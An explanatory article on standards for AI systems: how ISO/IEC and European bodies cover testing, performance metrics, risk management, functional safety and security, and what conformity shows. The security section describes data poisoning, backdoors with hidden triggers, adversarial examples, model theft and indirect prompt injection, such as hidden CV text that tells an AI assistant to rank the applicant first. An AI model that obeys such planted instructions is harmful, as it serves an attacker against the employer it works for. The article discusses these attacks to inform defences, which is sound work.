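# Standards for AI systems: what they cover, how benchmarks and open testing support them, and what conformity shows

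## What a standard is, and what is different about a learned system

A standard is a document in which a recognised body or community sets down requirements or methods for repeated use. Standards fix the size of shipping containers, the shape of plugs and the way laboratories measure lead in drinking water. A standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, must do, and how somebody can check. Dozens now exist. Most current AI systems are awkward to standardise because they are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Much of what engineers know about checking a machine against a standard depends on somebody having written its rules.

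Standards writers use the word "standard" more narrowly than most people do. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Under that definition, a standard needs both consensus and the approval of a recognised body. Much of what NIST publishes on AI doesn't qualify, including its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary guidance from a single agency. The definition also leaves out measurement standards, such as reference weights and reference materials. But groups outside the formal bodies write technical protocols, for AI agents among other things, that work as standards in practice, and excluding them seems pedantic.

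### Wording and kinds

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). Anyone claiming conformity must meet every "shall" that applies but is free to depart from a "should". The procedures that ISO and IEC use to keep their own documents current, reproduced by the Japanese standards organisations JISC/JSA (2026), contain both verbs. Before a standard reaches its review date, the committee "shall" receive a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The review behind that recommendation "should" consider whether the document has become outdated, so a review that skips this question still complies with the procedures.

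Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on occupational safety and standards, warn that judges and contract partners may expect a user to have known and followed a standard's recommendations as well as its requirements. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out. This advice is hard for a committee on AI to follow, because writing "should" is an easy way to handle anything the members could not settle.

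Standards also differ in what they apply to. A management-system standard covers how an organisation works, not how its product behaves. ISO 9001, the familiar standard on quality management, requires a furniture maker to set quality objectives, keep records and correct faults, but it sets no requirements for the furniture itself. Some management-system standards offer only guidance; ISO (2021) labels those with requirements "Type A".

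A product standard sets requirements that the product itself must meet. The European standard for bicycle helmets, for instance, limits the shock that reaches a dummy head when a laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil. A test-method standard specifies how to measure something but not what result is good enough. The octane number on a petrol pump comes from such a method, in which a laboratory burns the fuel in a specified engine and compares its knocking with that of reference fuels.

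In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and ISO/IEC 4213, which covers performance metrics for classification and similar tasks, is close to a test method. A general AI standard that sets a number the system itself must reach is much harder to write because of how AI works and where people use it.

### Who writes AI standards, and what gives them force

Much of the work on AI standards happens in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, shows working groups on foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational approaches. Joint groups deal with software testing, language processing and conformity assessment. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements. Either an outside body or the provider carries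 it out. The provider is the person or organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which sits under the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC and has a Danish secretariat. It adopts SC 42's documents where they fit and, according to CEN-CENELEC, writes others to support EU law and European policy. The engineers' association IEEE published a standard vocabulary for robotics in 2015. The European telecommunications institute ETSI works on the security of AI systems.

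American government agencies take part in standards work alongside many other groups and have no power to decide the outcome. NIST contributes mostly by doing the research needed before a standard can be written, sending experts to committees and building tools for the people who adopt the standard. It is also trying to speed up standards work through its Zero Drafts project, in which it picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a full draft before handing the text to a formal standards body.

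Governments care about who drafts standards. China's market regulator says it has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors, as People's Daily reported in *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The count is the regulator's own and doesn't show how many companies use the standards. NIST lists American pre-eminence in AI standards among its goals. A consensus standard can still reflect industrial policy, so anyone who relies on one has reason to check which companies and countries wrote it.

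Standards are voluntary in themselves, but laws and purchasing terms can give them legal weight. In the EU, a European body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support an EU law (EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act, is an example). Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning they are legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) describes federal agencies citing standards in purchasing and building them into regulations. Private buyers can cite them too. If a hospital group includes a standard in its purchase terms, the supplier promises to meet each applicable requirement that the standard states with "shall".

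### The American programme of 2016

An early US government view of what AI standards should cover appears in the 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. Strategy 6 of the plan, on measuring and evaluating AI, named ten areas that needed standards. The table lists these areas alongside some ISO/IEC projects to which NIST was contributing in 2026.

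| Area | What standards in it are for, in the 2016 plan | A related ISO/IEC project |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Managing complexity, upkeep and security; monitoring and controlling emergent behaviour | 25058, software quality for AI |
| Performance | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, accessibility, scalability | 25570, reliability assessment |
| Metrics | Quantifying what affects performance and compliance | 4213, metrics for classification and other tasks |
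| Safety | Evaluating risk management, hazard analysis, human-computer interaction, control systems and regulatory compliance | 25568, risks in generative AI |
| Usability | Effective, efficient and intuitive interfaces and controls | 25589, human-machine teaming |
| Interoperability | Interchangeable components, data and transaction models | None on NIST's list |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of information; cybersecurity | 27090, security of AI systems |
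| Privacy | Protecting information in processing, transit and storage | None on NIST's list |
| Traceability | Records of events; curation of data | 25870, data schema for incident reports |
| Domains | Vocabularies and frameworks for particular fields | 23281, overview of language-processing tasks |

The pairing is loose, and a gap means only that NIST named no project of its own there. The list is ten years old, but most of a current work programme fits under its headings, so it is still usable as a checklist. However, it mixes properties of a system, such as security, with tools for measuring them. It also has no heading for fairness or explainability, although the same plan describes explainability as a key research challenge and calls for metrics of both explainability and unintended bias.

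The government has since revised the programme but kept it. NIST's 2019 plan had nine areas, adding separate headings for risk management and trustworthiness and dropping those for privacy and traceability. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) carried over text from 2016 and judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid. It kept Strategy 6 and added an explicit link to NIST's risk framework.

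After the ten areas, the 2016 plan discusses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to measure and compare systems. According to NITRD, benchmarks supply the numbers from which committees develop standards, and later show whether a system complies. Its best example was NIST's test methods for emergency response robots, which included metrics and enough repetitions for statistically significant results, so that a fire department could compare models before buying one. The standards body ASTM International was turning the methods into formal standards, and a robot rescue competition used versions of them as challenges for researchers. The example covers every step from research to purchase, though the important abilities of these robots are fairly easy to observe. NITRD conceded that such work covered only a few domains.

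The next part of the programme was testbeds, which are controlled environments for experiments on realistic data. Agencies hold large amounts of sensitive data that they cannot hand out, so the plan proposed letting researchers work inside secure environments that the agencies run. The last part was community engagement, which meant involving users, companies and academics in writing standards and running benchmarks, as they already were in NIST's long-running evaluations of text search and face recognition. NITRD acknowledged that taking part costs money and proposed that agencies create an incentive by writing AI standards into their requests for proposals.

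NIST's 2024 plan sorted topics for AI standards by urgency and by how far the science had come. Terminology and testing methods were mostly ready for standards. Test datasets and conformity assessment needed more scientific work, and explainability needed a great deal more. The ranking was the same in the March 2026 presentation. So committees may be able to agree on how to test before they agree on what data to use or how to judge the results.

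### Programmed and learned components

The 2016 plan also distinguishes verification from validation, a distinction that helps explain the delay. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation establishes that it meets the user's operational needs.

The specification for a payroll program that works out income tax, for example, can state the right answer for every salary, because the tax code gives the bands and rates. A reviewer can compare the code with the specification line by line and test the salaries on either side of each band boundary. If an answer is wrong, the reviewer can find the line responsible.

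When a spam filter learns from examples, nobody writes down which of all possible messages count as spam. Developers collect messages, label them and train a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. A reviewer could find no errors in the code that trains and runs the model, and the filter could still discard job offers.

Learned systems differ from programmed ones in four ways that matter to a standard:

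1. No complete specification exists, so a tester has no document that gives the right output for every input.
2. Behaviour depends on the training data, which the provider often did not collect and cannot fully describe.
3. The same model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs.
4. The system changes after release, as the provider retrains or updates it, and the data it meets in use change as well.

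Ordinary software has most of these problems too. Big programs seldom have complete specifications, vendors patch them every week, and anything that runs across many servers can behave differently from one day to the next. On these points learned systems differ only in degree. The difference is greater after something goes wrong, because someone who finds a bug in the payroll program can work out which other salaries it affects, while someone who finds a misjudged message usually has to estimate the system's other errors. Bisconti and Galisai write that for many AI systems, no explanation of the inner mechanism yet counts as engineering proof of safety, so the case for safety has to rest on tests, statistics and an argument that connects them to the claim.

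Variation between runs is the easiest of the four to deal with in the laboratory, where a tester can get identical outputs by fixing the random seeds (the starting numbers from which a program derives its random choices), the hardware and the software versions. Those controls often fail in service, where a system runs across many machines under changing loads. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore ask for stable measurements instead of identical outputs. The laboratory takes a baseline under fixed conditions, varies the conditions in ways that resemble real operation, and reports how much the measured property changes. A standard can then set a limit on that change.

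The risk from an AI system depends as much on where it is used as on the model. Bisconti and Galisai describe a system that predicts equipment failure, where the risk depends on how operators read the estimate, how maintenance schedules change in response, and whether false alarms lead people to ignore it. This limits what horizontal standards, which are meant for AI in every sector, can require. They can require a provider to measure the miss rate and report the uncertainty, but they cannot sensibly set an acceptable rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. Acceptable rates have to come from sectoral standards, which cover a single field or use.

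### When a standard is meaningful

Writing AI standards now carries risks, but so does waiting. NIST warns that a standard written before the science can support it may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". NIST's 2019 plan notes that a late standard may fail because established products already hold the market. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to judge each proof from scratch.

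General committees standardise what people already know how to specify, such as risk management, documentation, logging and the form of the evidence, and leave each sector to set its own thresholds. This is probably the best they can do at present. However, a provider can conform fully to a horizontal standard without the buyer learning much about how often the system will be wrong.

A standard is meaningful to the extent that conformity supports a true inference about how a system behaves when people use it for its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions the provider specifies. A standard can have legal force and be popular yet support hardly any such inference. Management-system standards can also be meaningful in this sense. If organisations that follow one release systems that behave better, their conformity is evidence about those systems, but someone has to check whether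 the systems do behave better.

The helmet standard does well by this measure because a drop onto an anvil resembles a fall onto a road, and the helmet in the shop has the same design and materials as the one tested. With a learned system, each of these similarities needs its own evidence. The test may have measured something other than the property people care about. The data in use may differ from the test data, which is known as distribution shift, and the version now running may differ from the one that passed.

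## Choosing what to cover: software engineering, performance and safety

Anyone writing a standard for a learned system must first choose which properties to cover. Software engineering, performance and safety are three of the ten areas on the American list of 2016. Engineers had standards for all three long before they had useful neural networks, the learned systems of many simple connected units that most current AI uses. Most of the AI documents extend those older standards, and many are unfinished. In July 2026, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

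The table gives the latest known status of the main documents. The prefix "pr" marks a European draft. A technical report (TR) contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to one. A technical specification (TS) or publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements but needs less agreement than a full standard.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life-cycle processes for AI systems | Published 2023 |
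| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published 2023; second edition in final draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring classification performance | Published 2022; wider second edition in development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published; ballot on part 3 ran to April 2026 |
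| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Projects opened August 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German enquiry closed November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Published 2024; successor TS 22440 in development |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Published 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |

### Software engineering

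A learned system can fail because of ordinary software errors. For example, a model trained on temperatures in Celsius may be given Fahrenheit in service, or a clean-up script may delete every record with an empty field. These errors come from code that people wrote, and standard software practices catch many of them. A colleague who reviews the clean-up script may notice the deletion. A unit test, which is a small automatic check on one piece of code, can check that a temperature-conversion function turns 100 degrees Celsius into 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

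Code review and unit testing are of limited use for the learned part of an AI system. A neural network consists mostly of numbers set by training, often billions of them, and a reviewer can't find an error by reading through them. A unit test needs a right answer to compare with, and for most inputs nobody has written one down. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, also becomes less informative. In a simple image classifier, every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions, so one photograph can bring coverage of the model's code to 100%. If the developers fix an error by retraining, every number may change, so they have to rerun the tests that the model had already passed.

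ISO/IEC 5338 builds on the existing international standards for system and software life cycles. It keeps some of their processes, adapts others and adds three for AI: acquiring the knowledge the system needs, engineering the data, and continuous validation, which means checking after release that the model still does its job. An assessor would look for evidence that each process took place, such as plans, records of where the data came from, and monitoring results with the decisions that followed. The provider still decides how often to validate and what result is good enough.

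ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a list of the qualities a product can have, with agreed names and definitions. It takes the list that software engineers already use and adds qualities that matter for AI. Robustness comes under reliability. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. arc42's *ISO 25059*, a summary from a software-architecture project, lists it under security, so anyone who looked for it under safety would miss it.

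The quality model helps find gaps in a specification, but it doesn't measure anything by itself. A companion document, TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluation, and ISO is preparing a replacement with a set of measures, described in its *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)*. Reasonable evidence of conformity would be a table that pairs each relevant quality with a measure, a target that the provider sets, and a result. A project on how to assess conformity for one of these qualities, functional correctness, was out for ballot until 29 April 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

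Testing has its own series, ISO/IEC 42119. Its most important part so far, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), applies the general software-testing standards (the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series) to AI. It takes a risk-based approach, in which the team lists what could go wrong with the system and its development, then chooses tests to match. For example, a team worried that too few of the training pictures were taken at night can check the data for night scenes and then score the model separately on them. The specification has sections on specialist data-quality tests, model tests and coverage measures.

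Some established software testing techniques work well for AI systems. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, slightly darkening a photograph should leave its label unchanged, whatever the photograph shows. The tester can therefore work without a specification of the correct output for each input. However, the technique detects inconsistency rather than error, so a model that labels dogs as cats in all lighting conditions will pass this test.

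The evidence for conformity here is mostly two documents, a test plan based on the risks and a report of the tests and their results. The provider controls the list of risks. If a risk is left off the list, it isn't tested, and an assessor who checks only that the tests match the list will not notice. It would therefore make sense for a sectoral standard to supply a minimum list.

The rest of the series is still in development. ISO/IEC describe part 7 as guidance on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and part 8 as covering systems that generate text from prompts. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour). Its progress has been slow. ISO sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, 2025), and the Serbian standards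 institute dates the second to 6 February 2026 (ISS, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, 2026).

### Performance

The usual problem with performance claims is that the number is correct but gives the buyer little information. For example, a hypothetical fraud filter checks 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 80 of the fraudulent payments and mistakenly flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones.

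- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the system gets right: (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real positives that it finds: 80 / 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate.
- **Specificity** is the share of real negatives that it leaves alone: 9,702 / 9,900, or 98%.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are correct: 80 / 278, or about 29%.

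A filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than this filter's accuracy. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure when one class is rare, as it is in most cases where people want a warning.

Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on how common fraud is. If only 10 of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and about 200 false ones, for a precision of 4%. A supplier who tests on data rich in fraud can therefore report a higher precision than customers will get. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the number of frauds, but they can change if the frauds become harder to spot.

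The filter probably gives each payment a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a payment is flagged. Lowering the threshold finds more fraud but also flags more honest payments, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold. The area under the ROC curve is a common summary that covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment, and it is 0.5 for a system that guesses. It is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how well the filter works at the threshold the bank will use.

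**Calibration** concerns the scores themselves. If a filter presents its scores as probabilities and is well calibrated, about 70% of the payments it scores at 0.7 are fraudulent. A common way to measure the error is to sort the cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the actual share of positives:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of positives in bin b − average score in bin b|

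Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total number of cases. Calibration matters most when a person or another program acts on the score. It can't replace the other measures, because a filter that gave every payment in the first example a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would detect nothing.

**Robustness** is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions change. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines it as maintaining the level of performance "under any circumstances". No test can establish that, so a usable requirement has to name the circumstances it covers.

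ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers systems that sort things into classes. It defines measures of the kind above, along with versions for tasks with many classes, but much of it covers the conditions for a fair evaluation. The test data should represent the task, information from them should not leak into training, and comparisons between models should use suitable baselines and tests of statistical significance. An evaluator following it would produce a report detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the work. The provider, or whoever sets the threshold, still chooses the measure and the value it has to reach. Judging by its title on Portail Qualité's list, the second edition will extend the document to regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation.

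For robustness, the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes three families of methods, which are statistical, formal and empirical. Part 1 is an overview and, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Part 2 is about formal methods, and one of the properties it covers is stability. A classifier f is stable around an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest change the evaluator wants to allow. A proof of this covers every input within that distance, which is more than any finite set of tests can do. Part 2 also covers sensitivity (how strongly the output varies with the input, a different meaning from the one above), relevance (which inputs drive the output) and reachability (which states the system can get into).

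The proofs need more computation as networks grow, and the mathematical neighbourhood they cover often represents real conditions poorly. A bound on how much each pixel may change, for example, doesn't describe rain on a lens or a camera knocked sideways. A wrong answer can also be very stable, so proving stability doesn't prove correctness. Part 3, on statistical methods, may suit more systems, since an evaluator can sample realistic disturbances and estimate how often performance drops. ETUC report that its ballot ran until 27 April 2026. Portail Qualité lists the whole 24029 series as published in July, but it doesn't name the parts, and it lists all of 42119 as in development although part 2 was already out, so the list doesn't show whether part 3 has appeared. In every part, the provider chooses ε, the disturbances and the inputs to test around.

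The European drafts should turn these methods into requirements for high-risk systems. Under the EU's AI Act, these are systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some systems that are part of regulated products. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, 6 and 7, in the European Commission's request. In February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both, and ETUC reported that the working group's final version was about to go to the Commission. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the draft as covering performance metrics, testing frameworks and resilience to attack, with the second edition of TS 4213 supporting it on classification and regression.

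The committee then rearranged the series, and by July prEN 18229-2 was the draft on transparency. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a new part 4 on accuracy. DIN gives the same date for part 5 on robustness. Another page, for part 2, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract is about transparency, and it lists a DIN draft dated January 2027. A contract from early 2026 that cites prEN 18229-2 for accuracy now refers to the wrong document, so citations of it need the title and date as well as the number.

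StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes part 4 as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector, so part 4 is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity. For now, providers have to work from the AI Act itself, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the instructions for use to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The most solid evidence they can prepare is therefore a declared accuracy figure backed by a repeatable evaluation.

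### Safety

Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, which depends only partly on performance. A machine with a mediocre person-detector can be safe if a simple guard covers the blade. If the few people a detector misses are mostly children, it can be dangerous even though its overall performance is excellent. A system that works as intended can also cause harm when operators trust it too much and stop watching.

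The main European document is prEN 18228, on risk management. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hypothetical robot lawnmower that uses a camera to recognise people shows how the steps of risk management work.

The provider's management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider uses this policy to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains. If the mower's maker sets its criteria before it has test results, it cannot adjust them to match the mower's performance.

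To identify hazards, the provider starts from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft defines such misuse to include intentional acts, unintentional acts and interactions with other AI systems. For the mower, the intended purpose is cutting a private lawn by day, and one foreseeable misuse is running it at dusk during a party. The moving blade is the hazard, a child lying in long grass in front of it is a hazardous situation, and a cut to the child is the harm.

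**Estimating risk.** Suppose 10,000 mowers each meet a person five times a year, the camera misses one person in 1,000, and one miss in ten ends in an injury. That makes 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five injuries a year. This calculation assumes that misses are spread evenly across situations, which is often untrue of learned systems. A child lying in the grass is harder to recognise than an adult standing up, and also more likely to touch the blade, so the true number could be several times higher. The provider therefore needs to measure miss rates separately for the dangerous situations.

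**Evaluating and testing.** The provider compares the estimate with the criteria. The draft has a separate clause on testing, which covers a test plan, monitoring and reports. A subclause covers tests in real-world conditions, which are temporary trials for the intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The mower's maker would need to try it on real lawns, presumably with dummies.

**Controlling risk.** VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) puts safe design first among risk controls, then protective measures, with user information and training last. VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, notes that the AI Act does not rank these measures. The maker of a machine with a blade, for example, might first fit a blade that cannot cut deeply, then add a bumper that stops it on contact, and only then print a warning. A bumper that worked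 98% of the time would cut injuries from five a year to one every ten years. The provider then has to verify that each control is in place and works.

The provider evaluates the residual risk, which remains after controls are applied, first for each hazard and then overall. VDE explain that the system may not go on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the provider must describe the residual risks in the instructions for users. After release, the provider collects information from use, including logs, and reopens the risk analysis when that information warrants it.

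A risk management file records the plan, the analysis, the test results and the reasons for each decision. An assessor can check whether the file is complete and its reasoning consistent, but cannot compare the risk with a limit in the standard, because the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two mower makers could both conform, one with a criterion of one injury in ten years and the other with ten a year, provided each had set its criteria in the required way. A sectoral standard or a regulator has to set the acceptable level.

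The gap is wider for fundamental rights. Doctors can grade the severity of a cut hand, but it's much less clear how to grade the harm from a hiring system that wrongly turns down older applicants, or how to add that harm to other risks. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for rights, but annexes of this kind are informative, not binding. Following the standard also doesn't settle whether a system is high-risk, which depends on the legal criteria of the AI Act, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out.

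The text may still change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that experts had filed over 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. Greece took comments from 7 May to 30 June 2026 (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and Germany ran its enquiry on a German and English text from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows publication directly after a successful enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. The first edition could therefore come out with faults that reviewers have already reported. One is visible in the May draft, whose only normative reference (a document that users must also apply) is to prEN 18229-1 on "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the committee has since divided those subjects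 among three parts.

### Functional safety, road vehicles and the safety case

Functional safety is an older and stricter tradition. It covers the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the circuit that stops a press when a hand enters it. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades these functions on four integrity levels. At the third level, a function in continuous use should fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Nobody can show this by testing alone, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or some 3,400 years on one machine. For software, the standard therefore prescribes development techniques, with more required at higher levels, on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer faults.

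That theory is hard to apply when training produces the behaviour. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies five places where the functional safety standard for road vehicles fits machine learning badly.

ISO 26262's definition of a hazard was too narrow because it ties hazards to malfunctions. A driver who trusts a good assistance system too much can be hurt without any malfunction. Learned components can also have faults that the standard's fault analysis did not anticipate, for instance in the training data or the structure of the network. ISO 26262 also expects developers to refine safety requirements into detailed ones and test against them, but a training set is only a sample of the wanted behaviour, and nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues suggested partial specifications, such as a limit on how tall a pedestrian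 can be, which would rule out some errors.

Their fourth concern was how much of the vehicle the machine learning covers. The standard assumes a design that developers can divide into parts, but a single network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such parts to analyse. They therefore advised against using machine learning end to end. Their final concern was that many of the required software techniques assume code written by a programmer. Rules about pointers or loop structure, for example, do not apply to a trained network. They proposed stating the purpose of each technique and letting developers meet it by other means. This seems right, though it gives assessors a much harder job than checking whether each technique was used.

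Later documents addressed much of this, mostly outside ISO 26262. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a fault, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because of foreseeable misuse. This addresses the complaint about hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. It sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, with requirements, checks and maintenance, and covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI part, analyse its errors, test it and monitor it in operation. Conformity depends on an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the evidence supports the safety claim, but the carmaker still chooses the measures and targets. End-to-end networks still have no internal parts to inspect, and developers still build them despite the advice to avoid such designs.

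ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies across industries, classifies AI technology by whether existing functional safety standards can cover it fully, can cover it with extra methods, or cannot cover it with any known methods. It also classifies AI by how the system uses it. A learned component that decides when to stop a mower's blade needs much more evidence than one that only plans the mowing route while a separate, conventional circuit stops the blade. For many products, the easiest way to make a convincing safety claim is to keep the learned component out of the safety function. This works for machines that can simply stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally simple safe state, so its safety claim has to depend partly on the learned component. The successor, the TS 22440 series, should turn the report's guidance into requirements, but Portail Qualité still listed it as in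 development in July 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is built around a safety case, which the developer has to produce. The case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. The standard lists many things the case should address, from odd road users to maintenance errors, and calls for independent assessment. It also requires indicators that show whether the case still holds once the product is in use. If a safety case for the mower assumed one missed person in 1,000, for example, the maker would have to track misses in real gardens and revise the case if they were more frequent.

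UL 4600 makes it harder than prEN 18228 does to hide an unsafe product behind an orderly process, because the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. But UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum level of performance on the road either, and a well-written argument can still be wrong. The outcome depends heavily on whether the assessor knows the technology well enough to find a weak step in the argument and is independent enough to reject the case because of it.

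## Choosing what to cover: security, privacy and traceability

The maker of a robot lawnmower can estimate injuries from how often the camera misses a person, because people don't deliberately look for poses that the camera can't recognise. Attackers do look for such failures, so average error rates are a poor guide to security. The same is true of much of privacy, since somebody may try to extract personal data from a model. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, matters most after something has gone wrong.

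### Security

Stolen passwords and unpatched servers threaten AI systems as they threaten any software. Learned systems also have weaknesses of their own.

An attacker can poison the training data. For example, a spammer could open hundreds of email accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate, so that the filter learns to let them through. A subtler attacker could plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or pattern appears in the input. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know what triggers it.

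An attacker can exploit errors a model already makes by manipulating its input, without changing the model. A few stickers on a stop sign might lead a classifier to label it a speed limit sign, though drivers would still read it correctly. Security engineers call this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example.

Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection, mainly affect systems built on language models. A job applicant could add white text to a CV's white background, telling the employer's AI assistant to rank them first. This can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the employer's instructions, but doesn't guarantee it. The damage can be much greater if the assistant can take actions, such as forwarding the user's email.

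Finally, an attacker can steal the model. They can copy the file that contains its weights, the numbers set by training. They can also do it without breaking in, by sending the model a great many questions and training a second model on the answers.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. It requires developers to test every system for security before release, document where public training data came from, and publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. A customer can use it to check that the model they downloaded is the one the developer released, but not whether that model already contained a backdoor.

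The most useful provision against hidden instructions may be a long-standing rule from ordinary security, that developers and operators "shall" grant the system only the permissions it needs. An assistant with no permission to send email can't forward any, however persuasive the hidden text is. Using independent security testers is only recommended, with a "should".

An assessor can check most of this by asking for the test report, the hashes and the list of permissions. The exception is the provision that developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, which nobody can fully demonstrate. ETSI acknowledges in the same document that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls. In practice, an assessor will have to read the provision as a duty to withstand the attacks that someone has tested.

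CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, goes into more detail. It went out for national comment in May 2026. It covers poisoned data, poisoned models, manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model itself. For each, it has measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to limit the consequences. Against poisoned data, for instance, a provider might accept data only from known suppliers, look for suspicious groups of labels, and keep an earlier model to fall back on.

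The draft also has a clause on testing, which covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and red-team exercises. One subclause deals with what the testers assume the attacker knows. This can determine the result, because an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the most damaging change to an input, while one who sees only the outputs has to find it by trial and error.

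According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. However, the subclause on acceptance criteria shares one page with three others, so it is unlikely to set a threshold for each attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, as long as it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible in a young field, but it requires an assessor who can recognise a bad justification. One subclause of about a page covers the threats specific to generative AI, including hidden instructions.

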